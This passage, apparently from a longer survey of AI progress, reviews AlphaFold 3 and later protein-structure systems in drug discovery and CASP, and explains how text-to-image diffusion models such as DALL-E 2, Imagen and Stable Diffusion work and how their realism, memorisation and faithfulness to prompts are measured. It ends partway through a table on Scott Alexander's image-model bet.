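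Docking into measured structures gave similar results, so AlphaFold's predictions weren't the main problem. The docking software was poor at telling which molecules bind to a structure. When the team used machine learning to re-estimate how strongly the compounds would bind, the average rose to as much as 0.63.

Docking can still find useful molecules for some proteins. *AlphaFold accelerated discovery of psychotropic agonists targeting the trace amine–associated receptor 1* reports a successful search for compounds that activate a receptor of interest for psychiatric drugs. The receptor belongs to a family targeted by more than a third of US-approved drugs, and many of its members have no measured structure.

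In 2024, Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs introduced AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of a protein together with the molecules attached to it, including DNA, RNA and potential drugs. This avoids a separate docking step. CASP16's organisers ran it on 229 combinations of a protein and a small molecule, nearly all from drug companies' own projects. *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* (Gilson, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2025) reports that it averaged 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well the predicted contacts match the real ones. The best competing group scored 0.69, though competitors couldn't yet use AlphaFold 3 for this task.

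The median error was just over 1 Å. Kryshtafovych and colleagues suggest that a chemist choosing which compound to make next would want an error below 1 Å, so roughly half of the predictions were accurate enough for that purpose.

Groups did much worse at predicting how strongly each compound binds. Gilson and colleagues scored their rankings with Kendall's tau, which compares every possible pair of compounds:

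$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The best result was 0.42, which means about 71% of pairs were in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Because laboratory measurements contain errors, even a perfect method would be expected to reach only about 0.73, or 86% of pairs. In a second round, the organisers gave groups the measured structures of the complexes, but the predictions didn't improve. As in the antibiotic study, the difficulty was judging how strong the binding was.

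### AlphaFold 3 on proteins and complexes

AlphaFold 3 predicted single proteins only modestly better than AlphaFold 2. In CASP16, its median score matched that of a server running AlphaFold 2, but it made fewer bad mistakes and scored more than ten points higher on seven targets. Scores for single proteins have barely risen since 2022. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think most predictions now match the experiments about as closely as experimental error allows. Large proteins are the main exception. The best prediction scored below 90 for 21 of the 54 units assessed, and 18 of those came from targets with at least 500 residues.

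Protein complexes leave more room for improvement. Even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of them to high accuracy, according to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*. Antibodies attached to their targets are especially hard to predict. Proteins in an ordinary complex have often evolved together, so mutations in one tend to match mutations in the other, but an antibody and a virus protein lack this shared history. For RNA, a molecule related to DNA, the new methods were no better than traditional ones, and both did badly when no similar structure was known.

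### Evidence on whether the models have learned physics

AlphaFold 3 and similar programs seem to do worse on unfamiliar molecules than on familiar ones. A program that had learned how atoms attract and repel each other should do about equally well on both. The drug compounds in CASP16 were fairly easy to predict because structures of the same proteins, often with similar compounds attached, were already public. Kryshtafovych and colleagues cite a separate benchmark in which accuracy fell dramatically on new kinds of complex. CASP16 had only one target of that kind, and one group predicted it accurately.

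A good result can also be hard to interpret when the model was trained on similar structures. *Ultra-large virtual screening unveils potent agonists of the neuromodulatory orphan receptor GPR139* reports that AlphaFold 3 placed a molecule in a brain receptor with an error of 2.7 Å, compared with 2.9 Å for ordinary docking, but AlphaFold 3's training data had included structures of that receptor.

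*Stable simulations do not guarantee functional engagement* describes a cleaner test with the drug seladelpar, using two structures released after AlphaFold 3's training cutoff. For one receptor, all five predictions were 2.3 to 2.6 Å from the measured position. For a closely related receptor, four of the five had the drug facing the wrong way, with errors of about 8 Å. The fifth was closer, at 3.5 Å, but AlphaFold 3 gave it the lowest confidence, so a chemist without the measured structure would have chosen one of the other four.

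Single mutations are another useful test, because changing one residue can alter or destroy a protein's structure. AlphaFold 2 relies heavily on related sequences, which stay almost the same when one residue of the target changes, so it may predict the normal structure for a damaged protein. The 2022 round of CASP included a protein in which one mutation makes parts of two copies swap places, and several groups predicted this correctly even though nobody had seen the swap before. This shows that such predictions are possible, but one protein is too little evidence for doctors to rely on them when interpreting patients' mutations.

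Adding explicit physics sometimes improves predictions, which suggests that the networks haven't fully learned it. The most successful group on antibody complexes in CASP16 combined AlphaFold with a traditional docking program based on physical forces. Its predictions were still poor for three of the eight targets. The group also generated an unusually large number of candidates, which may explain part of its success.

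### Newer systems and CASP17

By late 2026, AlphaFold 3 was no longer the most accurate system. In February, Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis founded to develop drugs, said its Drug Design Engine was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of proteins with small molecules. The company does not share the system. It also said its models matched or beat the best physics-based simulations. The chief executive of Schrödinger, which sells such simulations, objected that Isomorphic had given too little detail to support this, according to an article carried by Patsnap Synapse.

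*The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3*, by Tamarind Bio, reports that three free models, ESMFold2, Protenix-v2 and OpenDDE, beat AlphaFold 3 in the company's own tests. Tamarind was sceptical at first because many earlier claims of this kind had failed when others checked them. In *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*, Callaway and Naddaf (2026) also describe ESMFold2's open atlas of predicted structures, which goes far beyond AlphaFold's database.

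*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) reports that even general-purpose coding agents can now predict protein structures reasonably well if they can search databases of sequences and structures. Without the databases, their accuracy drops sharply, and they are barely better than chance at picking the best of their own attempts.

For CASP17, held in 2026, the organisers wanted targets that existing programs would struggle to predict, and told laboratories that a structure was probably too easy if AlphaFold 3 could predict it well. CASP (2026) lists antibody complexes, drug-like molecules, RNA and proteins with several shapes among the priorities. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, written for China's Xinhua news agency, that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took first place in several categories, including single proteins and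 antibody complexes. The team's program, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction systems side by side and picks the best structure. Results from CASP16 had suggested that this could work, since at least one group had made an accurate prediction for almost every drug compound. A first place doesn't show how closely the predictions matched experiment, and the harder targets make comparison with earlier rounds difficult.

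### AI-designed drugs in clinical trials

No drug discovered or designed with AI had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). Several have reached human trials, and some have failed in them. Zasocitinib is the closest to approval, and the FDA is expected to decide on it in early 2027. Nimbus discovered it using physics-based simulation along with machine learning, and people disagree about whether it counts as an AI drug. Its approval would therefore be weak evidence for the value of AlphaFold.

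Isomorphic Labs is a more direct test, because it grew out of AlphaFold and designs its drugs with AlphaFold's successors. It has not yet announced a trial in people. Hassabis once gave the end of 2025 as the date for the first trials, later said he had misspoken, and then expected them by the end of 2026. On 17 November 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding and good preclinical results in cancer and immune diseases, and said it was still moving its first drugs towards trials.

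A drug entering trials will probably take years to reach patients, and most drugs never do. By the FDA's figures, about 70% of drugs pass the first phase of trials, 33% of those pass the second and 25% to 30% of the remainder pass the third, so about 6% or 7% get through all three. Many fail because they are unsafe or don't help patients, and a chemist can't detect either problem from the structure of the protein the drug binds to.

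## How DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion made realistic images from text

A request for a picture of a corgi in a birthday hat has no single correct answer, so researchers can't check image generators the way biologists check a predicted protein structure against a measured one. Instead, they compare the generated images statistically with real photographs, or ask people which pictures look more real. Both kinds of test show rapid improvement between 2021 and 2022, but flaws in each make the size of the improvement hard to measure.

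### Early systems and DALL-E

In *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (2021), Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues trace modern work on the problem to 2015, when a neural network trained on captioned images first produced new scenes from text. A year later, other researchers got sharper results from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other, one to produce images and the other to tell them from real ones. AttnGAN (2017) and its successors improved on this, but their pictures still had distorted or illogically placed objects and foregrounds that blended into the background.

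Most earlier text-to-image systems had learned from small sets of captioned images. The OpenAI team suspected that small datasets and models were holding the field back, so they collected 250 million images with text from the internet and used them to train DALL-E, a model with 12 billion parameters.

DALL-E works much like a language model. One network compresses each picture of 256 by 256 pixels into a grid of 32 by 32 codes, with 8,192 possible values for each code. A second network can turn the grid back into a picture, though it may lose fine details such as the texture of a cat's fur or the writing on a shop sign. The main model treats the caption and the codes as one sequence. Given a caption, it predicts the codes one at a time until it has all 1,024.

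The team generated 512 pictures for each caption and used another OpenAI system, CLIP, to pick the best. CLIP has one network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another that does the same for a caption. Training pushes the two lists closer together if the caption belongs to the image and further apart if it doesn't, so their similarity measures how well a picture fits a description.

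When groups of five people compared DALL-E's pictures with those of a leading GAN, the majority found DALL-E's more realistic 90% of the time. The pictures were generated from captions in COCO, a collection of captioned photographs of everyday scenes. DALL-E hadn't trained on COCO's captions, but its training data did contain some of the photographs. The researchers checked whether this overlap affected their results and found no appreciable difference.

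### How diffusion works

The best-known systems of 2022 used diffusion instead of predicting codes one at a time. A diffusion model learns to remove noise, which lets it turn random pixels into a picture. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) showed that this method could produce high-quality images.

The researchers first define a way of ruining a picture in 1,000 small steps. After $t$ steps, the noisy picture is

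$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\varepsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the original picture, with every pixel value scaled to between −1 and 1. The noise $\varepsilon$ is a set of random numbers, one for each pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The number $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ increases. With Ho and colleagues' settings, the original picture has a weight of about 0.28 halfway through and has almost disappeared by the end, when its weight is about 0.006.

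Training repeats these steps many times:

1. The program picks a training picture, a step number $t$ and some noise, all at random.
2. It mixes the picture and the noise using the formula above. The formula goes straight to step $t$, so there's no need to add the noise a little at a time.
3. The network receives the mixture and the step number, and predicts the noise.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between the predicted noise and the real noise.

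Nobody has to label anything for this, because the program added the noise itself and knows the right answer.

Predicting the noise is equivalent to predicting the picture. Suppose a pixel has a value of 0.8, $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is 0.25 and the noise is −0.4. The noisy value is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.866 × (−0.4), or about 0.054. If the network correctly predicts −0.4, rearranging the formula gives the original 0.8.

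To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and works backwards from step 1,000:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}}\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

The network predicts the noise as $\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$, and $\alpha_t$ sets how much noise the ruining process adds at step $t$ ($\bar{\alpha}_t$ is the product of the $\alpha$ values up to that step). The program subtracts a small part of the predicted noise, then adds a little fresh noise, $z$, scaled by $\sigma_t$.

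The network can't remove all the noise at once because almost any picture could be hidden in pure noise, and the guess with the lowest average error would be a blurry mixture of all of them. Removing a little noise makes the picture slightly more definite, so the next prediction has fewer possibilities to average over. The drawback is that the network has to run 1,000 times to make one picture, while a GAN runs once. Later methods need far fewer steps.

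### Steering the picture with text

Ho and colleagues' model could generate images of churches and bedrooms after training on photographs of them, but users could not describe the one they wanted. A text-to-image system also needs a text encoder, a network that turns the prompt into lists of numbers. At every step, the diffusion network uses attention, as AlphaFold 2 does, to draw on these numbers when it predicts the noise.

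Giving the network the prompt is not enough to make it follow the prompt closely. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, compared two ways of strengthening its effect, and people preferred the results of a method called classifier-free guidance. The team replaced 20% of the captions with blank text during part of the training, so that the network learned to predict noise both with and without a description. At each step of making a picture, the system makes both predictions and combines them:

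$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \varepsilon_u + w(\varepsilon_c - \varepsilon_u)$$

The network's prediction is $\varepsilon_u$ without the prompt and $\varepsilon_c$ with it. The difference between them is the effect of the prompt, and the guidance weight $w$ controls how much the system exaggerates it. At $w = 0$ the system ignores the prompt, and at $w = 1$ it uses $\varepsilon_c$ unchanged. If the prediction for a pixel is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, a weight of 3 gives 0.5.

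Raising the guidance weight $w$ makes the pictures match the prompt better and, up to a point, look more realistic. It also makes them more alike. When OpenAI researchers raised the weight in GLIDE for "a green vase filled with red roses", the pictures converged on the same camera angle, colours and size.

Very high guidance weights produce garish, unnatural colours. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, traced this to predicted pixel values outside the range from −1 to 1, which were absent from the training data. Each step builds on the previous one, so the error grows. If too many values are out of range at any step, their system, Imagen, limits the most extreme ones and scales the rest down to fit. Imagen could therefore use much higher weights without ruining the picture.

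### GLIDE, DALL-E 2 and Imagen

GLIDE came out in December 2021 and allows an unusually fair comparison between diffusion and DALL-E's older approach. It was trained on the same data as DALL-E with about the same amount of computing, and its main model was less than a third of the size. People still judged its pictures more photorealistic than DALL-E's 87% of the time, so most of the improvement must have come from the method. OpenAI released only a small version trained on filtered data because it feared the full model would make convincing disinformation easier to produce.

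DALL-E 2 followed in April 2022. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) describes its two stages. The first model predicts the CLIP embedding of an image that would suit the caption. The second, a diffusion model based on GLIDE, turns this embedding into a 64 by 64 pixel image. Two more diffusion models enlarge the image to 256 by 256 and then 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

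DALL-E 2's two-stage design mostly improved variety. In comparisons with GLIDE, people judged DALL-E 2's pictures more diverse 70.5% of the time. They judged them more photorealistic 48.9% of the time, which is a tie given the margin of error of 3.1 points. The first stage sets the content of the scene and can choose different content on each run. A higher guidance weight in the second stage can therefore improve the lighting and shadows without making every picture the same.

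In May 2022, Google's Imagen did better than DALL-E 2 with a simpler design. Its text encoder, T5-XXL, is a language model with 4.6 billion parameters trained only on text, and Saharia and colleagues left its weights unchanged. Imagen's first diffusion model makes a picture of 64 by 64 pixels, and two others enlarge it to the same final size as DALL-E 2's. The researchers found that a larger text encoder improved the pictures much more than a larger diffusion model did. This may be because text without pictures is so plentiful that a language model can learn about far more things, and the relations between them, than captions describe.

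Google didn't let the public use Imagen. Part of its training data came from LAION-400M, a public collection in which an audit had found pornography and racist slurs. The team's checks also suggested that the model tended to show people with lighter skin and to depict professions according to Western gender stereotypes.

### Midjourney and Stable Diffusion

Many people first used an image generator in the summer of 2022. Midjourney, a small independent company, opened its service to the public in July but didn't publish a technical description. In August, Stability AI and its research partners released Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download and run on a home computer with a good graphics card.

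Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, which means it adds and removes noise in a compressed version of the picture. According to *Food-500 Cap* (2023), a benchmark paper that tested several image generators, it therefore needs less computation than a system that works directly on pixels. A 512 by 512 pixel picture has three colour values per pixel, or 786,432 numbers in total. The compressed version is a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers in each cell, or 16,384 in total, so the diffusion network handles 48 times fewer numbers at every step. A separate network then expands the result into a full picture in a single pass.

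Compression works because much of the data in a photograph describes differences that nobody notices. Ho and colleagues had found that most of the data their model used to encode a picture described imperceptible details. The compression network can discard many of these details, leaving the diffusion network to generate the content.

DALL-E 2 and Imagen also saved computation by starting with very small pictures. Imagen's first stage handles 12,288 numbers, slightly fewer than Stable Diffusion does. But Imagen then needs two more diffusion models to add detail, and each must run many times on larger pictures.

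Stable Diffusion was also small, with about 1 billion parameters including its text encoder. At two bytes each, these take up 2 gigabytes of memory, and home graphics cards often had 8 to 12. Imagen's 7.6 billion parameters would take up 15 gigabytes, and the original DALL-E's 12 billion took up 24, more than many specialised data-centre chips could hold at the time.

### Measuring realism with FID

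Researchers usually compared these systems by their Fréchet inception distance (FID), for which lower is better. To calculate it, a program runs a large set of real photographs and a large set of generated pictures through Inception, an older network trained to recognise objects. It takes 2,048 numbers from inside the network for each picture. These describe features such as shapes and textures. The program then compares the two sets of numbers:

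$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

$\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the averages for the real and generated pictures. The covariance matrices $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ describe how much each feature varies and which features vary together. $\operatorname{Tr}$ adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal.

With a single feature, the FID is the squared difference between the real and generated pictures' averages plus the squared difference between their standard deviations. If the real pictures have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the generated ones have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, the FID is (0 − 1)² + (1 − 2)², or 2. A generator can therefore score badly because its pictures are wrong on average or because they vary too much or too little.

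On COCO, the standard test uses 30,000 randomly chosen captions. The scores below come from Saharia and colleagues, except for Parti's, which *From paintbrush to pixel* (2023), a review of AI-generated art, reports:

| System | Trained on COCO? | FID |
|---|---|---|
| AttnGAN (2017) | Yes | 35.49 |
| XMC-GAN (2021) | Yes | 9.33 |
| DALL-E (2021) | No | 17.89 |
| GLIDE (2021) | No | 12.24 |
| DALL-E 2 (2022) | No | 10.39 |
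| Imagen (2022) | No | 7.27 |
| Parti (2022) | No | 7.23 |

The fall from AttnGAN's 35.49 to Imagen's 7.27 in five years understates the progress in one respect, because AttnGAN had trained on the kind of pictures in the test and Imagen hadn't. Parti, another Google system, scored about the same as Imagen without using diffusion. It predicts image codes in sequence, as DALL-E did. When Google fine-tuned Parti on COCO, its score fell to 3.22.

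### What is wrong with FID

FID doesn't always match human judgement. DALL-E 2 has a clearly better FID than GLIDE, but people found the two about equally photorealistic. This is probably because FID heavily penalises a lack of variety.

Another reason to be cautious about FID is that XMC-GAN, a 2021 system, scores better than DALL-E 2 even though it can produce a far narrower range of pictures. XMC-GAN was trained on COCO, so it had learned what COCO photographs tend to look like. FID partly measures how closely pictures resemble a particular photo collection, and a picture can be excellent without resembling the photos in that collection.

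The best scores also didn't come from the kind of pictures that impressed the public. The DALL-E 2 and Imagen teams got their best scores with guidance weights of only 1.25 and 1.35 in the main image model, because higher weights reduce variety. But people tend to prefer the look of pictures made with higher weights.

FID also doesn't depend on the captions. If someone paired each of a system's 30,000 pictures with the wrong caption, its score would stay the same. Researchers use other tests to measure whether a picture shows what the prompt describes.

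Small differences between published scores may mean little. Saharia and colleagues give DALL-E's FID as 17.89, while the DALL-E 2 paper gives about 28, a difference twice as large as the one between GLIDE and Imagen. The score also depends on which real photographs are used for comparison. On a set of small pictures, Ho and colleagues' model scored 3.17 against the training photographs and 5.24 against the test photographs. FID is good evidence that the systems of 2022 were far better than those of 2017, but not that Parti was better than Imagen.

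### Did people think the pictures were real?

Saharia and colleagues also asked people to judge how real Imagen's pictures looked. Imagen made a picture from the caption of each of 200 COCO photographs, and raters saw the picture and the photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more real. The researchers excluded anyone who got more than a fifth of the control questions wrong, which left 73 ratings for each picture.

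Raters chose Imagen's picture 39.5% of the time (the paper's text gives 39.2%). The figure would have been 50% if they couldn't tell the difference, and close to zero if Imagen's pictures had always looked fake. It rose to 43.9% when captions mentioning people were excluded, either because faces and bodies were harder for Imagen than other subjects or because people notice mistakes in them more quickly.

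This was a remarkable result for 2022, but the test pictures were only 256 by 256 pixels, too small to show many of the flaws that would be visible on a full screen. Imagen's paper at least gives the number of pictures and ratings. Otani (2023), in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text to Image Generation*, found that papers in the field used very different procedures and mostly left out how many people had rated each picture.

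In later studies, people looked at one picture at a time and had to decide whether it was a photograph. An accuracy of 50% is what guessing would give if half the pictures were real:

| Study | Pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| *Bridging the Gap* (2025) | Everyday scenes | 69% |
| *Bridging the Gap* (2025) | Special scenes | 60% |
| Pavão (2025) | Difficult cases, Midjourney | 54% |
| *Frontier vision-language models* (2026) | Portraits, ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 | about 85% |

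In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), participants correctly recognised about 80% of the photographs but only 58% of the generated everyday scenes and 40% of the generated special scenes. Most of their mistakes were therefore generated pictures that they took for photographs. Yet 70% of one group and 89% of the other said they leaned towards "AI-generated" when unsure, so many of the pictures that fooled them evidently didn't make them unsure. Showing people a few examples beforehand raised their accuracy on generated pictures from 42% to 56%.

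*We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), which tested 165 participants, reported the lowest accuracy. The title is too sweeping for the experiment, because Pavão deliberately chose 120 hard cases. But the experiment does show what someone trying to deceive people could achieve, since they would generate many pictures and publish only the most convincing ones. Participants improved little when they repeated the test.

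People seem to do much better with portraits. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that young adults recognised 88.9% of Imagen 3's portraits and 80.4% of those made with ChatGPT-4o. Their confidence correlated only loosely with their accuracy (0.38). As the title indicates, the best AI models that can process images now do better than young adults.

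It's surprising that people do so well on portraits. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) describes earlier studies in which people often couldn't tell faces made by GANs from real ones and rated the generated faces as more trustworthy. Some generated faces, especially white ones, passed as human more often than real faces did. People may since have learned what AI portraits look like. The newer pictures may also have a recognisable style, since many participants in the 2026 study pointed to a painting-like look or to the texture.

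*Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of fake legal evidence, also finds that results conflict, and cites a large multi-country study in which people often did no better than chance. People's accuracy depends so much on which pictures they are shown that no single figure can summarize it. By 2025, people could still spot many ordinary AI pictures, but a carefully chosen one would fool about half of the people who saw it.

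### Do the models copy their training images?

A model could make realistic pictures by reproducing photographs from its training data. If these models mainly did that, the results above would be much less impressive, and the companies would be distributing other people's work.

Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, searched Stable Diffusion's output for copies of its training images. They took the captions of the 350,000 images that appeared most often in the training data and generated 500 pictures from each, or 175 million in total. Different starting noise normally leads to different pictures, so if many of the 500 were almost identical, the model had probably memorised an image. The researchers then compared those pictures with the original.

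Researchers found 94 training images that Stable Diffusion had reproduced almost exactly by a strict numerical measure, and 109 when they also judged by eye, or about one in 3,200 of the images they tried. The rate for a typical training image should be far lower, because they picked the most duplicated images, which a model is more likely to memorise. Ordinary users also rarely type the exact caption of a training image.

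Stable Diffusion is also too small to contain copies of more than a tiny fraction of its training images. Its parameters take up about 2 gigabytes, and Carlini and colleagues put the training set at 160 million images. That leaves roughly 12 bytes per image, enough to store a dozen letters of text. Nearly everything the model generates must therefore come from patterns that many images share.

Copying is still a problem. The search could find only images that the model reproduced from their own captions, so 109 is a minimum. Larger models may memorise more. The researchers tried 500 unusual images from Imagen's training data and recovered three, each of which appeared only once in the data. The same method recovered none of 10,000 unusual images from Stable Diffusion's training data. A low average rate also doesn't help a person whose private photograph is copied. The researchers counted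 only near-exact copies, so their results don't address artists' complaint that the models imitate their style.

### The best image models of 2026

By 2026, people who work with images found the best generated pictures about as convincing as photographs. *Best AI Image Models 2026* (Rebules, 2026) describes a test in which 13 production professionals compared leading models with one another and with real photographs. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 ranked above the photographs overall, but it had no statistically clear lead over them in direct comparisons. The test had few judges, and Everypixel, the company that ran it, sells AI image tools. Even so, a tie with photographs is a clear advance on Imagen's 39.5%.

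OpenAI's models also lead at least one public ranking. On the site Design Arena in November 2026, different versions of GPT Image 2 placed ahead of the top Chinese model, SenseNova U1 Pro, which came sixth for both generating and editing images, according to EconoTimes' *SenseNova U1 Pro Places Sixth in Both Design Arena Image Rankings*. On another site, Arena, users vote between pictures without knowing which model made them. The highest Chinese model there was ByteDance's Seedream 5.5, which entered in 11th place at the end of November with 1,296 points, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). These votes measure which pictures users prefer, and those may not be the most realistic ones.

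The professionals in Everypixel's test found no single model best for everything. GPT Image 2 was the most precise but slow, Google's Nano Banana 2 suited quick revisions, and Alibaba's Qwen Image 2 was good for controlled editing. Rebules notes that weak models used to be easy to rank because they garbled text, got anatomy wrong or drew the wrong number of objects. The best models now make these mistakes less often, and people disagree more about which picture is better.

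## Whether image models draw what the prompt describes

Two studies from 2022 seem to disagree about how often image models drew what the prompt described. In one, people judged Imagen's pictures to be as faithful to their captions as real photographs were to theirs. In the other, people judged that only about 22% of DALL-E 2's pictures matched the prompt.

### Two results from 2022

Saharia and colleagues tested Imagen on 200 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Raters saw a caption with either Imagen's picture or the original photograph and said whether the caption described the image accurately. "Yes" counted as 100, "somewhat" as 50 and "no" as 0. Imagen averaged 91.4 and the photographs 91.9, a difference within the margins of error.

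Conwell and Ullman (2022), in *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, gave DALL-E 2 prompts that each stated one of 15 simple relations. Eight were physical, such as "in", "on" and "under", and seven involved actions, such as pushing, chasing and helping. They paired things at random, so many of the combinations were odd. When they asked 169 people which pictures matched the prompts, average agreement was 16.9% for the physical relations and 28.4% for the actions. The figure for actions may be too high, because some actions are hard to tell apart in a still picture. Most people will accept a picture of a robot and a person holding hands as "helping", but also as "hindering".

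The studies tested different models, but the prompts probably explain more of the gap. COCO captions describe ordinary scenes. If a caption contains the words "man", "horse" and "riding", a model can draw the right picture without using their order, because the man would normally be the rider. Word order matters much more when the prompt describes an unusual scene.

COCO was too easy to separate good models, so Saharia and colleagues wrote DrawBench, a set of 200 prompts in 11 categories. The categories include colours, numbers of objects, spatial relations, written text, rare words and misspelled prompts. Some prompts came from Reddit, and others from an early critique of DALL-E 2 by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, the computer scientist Ernest Davis and Scott Aaronson. Raters compared eight pictures from one model with eight from another, and strongly preferred Imagen to DALL-E 2 for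 both realism and faithfulness to the prompt. DrawBench only ranks models against each other, so it doesn't show how often Imagen got a prompt right.

### Why the models mixed up relations

Conwell and Ullman contrast the prompts "a spoon in a cup" and "a cup on a spoon". Photographs often show the first arrangement and almost never the second. A model that uses only the words "spoon" and "cup" will draw a spoon in a cup for both prompts, so its image will match the first prompt even though the model ignored how the objects were related.

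DALL-E 2 was prone to this because it relied on CLIP. In CLIP's training, the wrong captions for a picture usually mentioned different things, so the words alone were enough to identify the right one, and the training did little to make CLIP learn what their order meant. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) compares this to treating a sentence as a bag of words. If CLIP's embeddings for the two spoon prompts are nearly the same, the part of DALL-E 2 that draws the picture can't recover the difference.

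*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that CLIP ignores structure when it compares text with pictures, but not when it handles text alone. Some information about word order may therefore remain in the text embedding without being linked to anything in the picture.

The training captions also contained little information about where objects were or which were absent. People seldom write where the spoon is in relation to the cup, since anyone looking at the picture can see it, and they have even less reason to list what is missing. *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, a survey of these failures by Vatsa, Bharati and Singh, describes a near-total absence of explicit negation in the training data. A model trained on the word "lamp" only alongside pictures of lamps will tend to draw one when the prompt asks for a desk without a lamp.

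### Better text encoders and better captions

Google addressed this problem in Imagen by using T5-XXL, an encoder trained only on text, including many sentences in which word order changes the meaning. Saharia and colleagues compared versions of Imagen that used T5-XXL and CLIP's encoder. The two got similar automatic scores on COCO, but raters preferred the T5-XXL version in all 11 categories of DrawBench. The better encoder helped most with unusual prompts, which supports the explanation for the gap between the two studies.

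OpenAI credits much of DALL-E 3's improvement to training on longer and more accurate captions written by a model. GPT-4 also rewrites each prompt before DALL-E 3 generates an image. It may turn a request for a box on a cylinder into a paragraph that describes the lighting and specifies a rectangular box balanced on the flat top of an upright cylinder.

### DALL-E 3 on relations, numbers and negation

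In *Relations, Negations, and Numbers*, Conwell, Tawiah-Quashie and Ullman (2024) wanted to test the image model without GPT-4's help, so they told the system to use their prompts unchanged. They showed people 18 pictures at a time and had them click on every one that matched the prompt. The experiments had 178 participants in total.

For seven physical relations, agreement averaged 45% for DALL-E 3, compared with 16.9% for DALL-E 2 on similar prompts. Agreement was highest for "in" and "near" and lowest for "under" and "tied to". Part of the improvement may come from familiarity with common arrangements. The researchers looked up how often parts of each prompt, such as "a potato under" and "under a spoon", occur in Google's collection of books, and found that DALL-E 3 did better on prompts with more common phrases (a correlation of 0.43).

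*Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) reports higher figures for DALL-E 3, with agreement above 80% for "on", "near" and "in". The choice of objects may explain some of the difference. Conwell and colleagues used only five prompts for each relation, so one or two strange pairs of objects could lower the average a lot. Both studies found a large improvement over DALL-E 2.

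Counting was reliable only for very small numbers. People accepted the pictures of one object in about 75% of their judgments but the pictures of six in only 9%, with acceptance falling sharply at four. In a further test with requests for up to 96 objects, DALL-E 3 approximated the requested number rather than counting exactly. It usually drew too many when asked for fewer than about 48, and its errors grew with the number requested.

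Negation was the hardest of the three. When the prompt asked for something other than a potato or a sheep, DALL-E 3 nearly always drew the potato or the sheep. Agreement with the prompt was 12.3%, and rose to 40.7% when GPT-4 rewrote the prompts. In about 13% of cases, GPT-4 replaced the forbidden object with another, such as an apple, and the researchers expected this substitution to work almost every time. In 71%, it kept the forbidden object in the text and added suggestions, and the picture often showed the forbidden object along with everything suggested.

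Conwell and colleagues also tried a system in which GPT-4 first laid out a labelled box for each object, and a version of Stable Diffusion then filled in the boxes. Agreement on the relation prompts was only 29.4%. For a blanket covering a potato, GPT-4 put a small potato box inside a large blanket box. Flat boxes can't show that one object hides another, so the image model tended to put the potato on top of the blanket.

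### Scott Alexander's bet

In June 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 that image models would soon handle such prompts. Vitor thought the problem was "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building human-level AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, they chose five prompts, including an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick and a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail. The best model available on 1 June 2025 would get ten attempts at each. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one picture was right in every detail.

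Alexander claimed victory after three months in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, based on pictures from Imagen. Imagen wouldn't generate people, so the pictures showed robots instead. Readers objected that the details were wrong. Alexander withdrew the claim after staff at the data-labelling company Surge AI checked the pictures and accepted only the cat in a top hat. The llama had no clear bell on its tail, and the robot farmer looked little like a farmer and wasn't obviously in a cathedral.

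Forecasters were too optimistic as well. The community forecast in Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) gave a 90% chance that a model would satisfy Surge's founder, Edwin Chen, by the end of 2023. None did. The results over the three years were:

| Date | Model | Prompts correct | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 of 5 | Surge AI |
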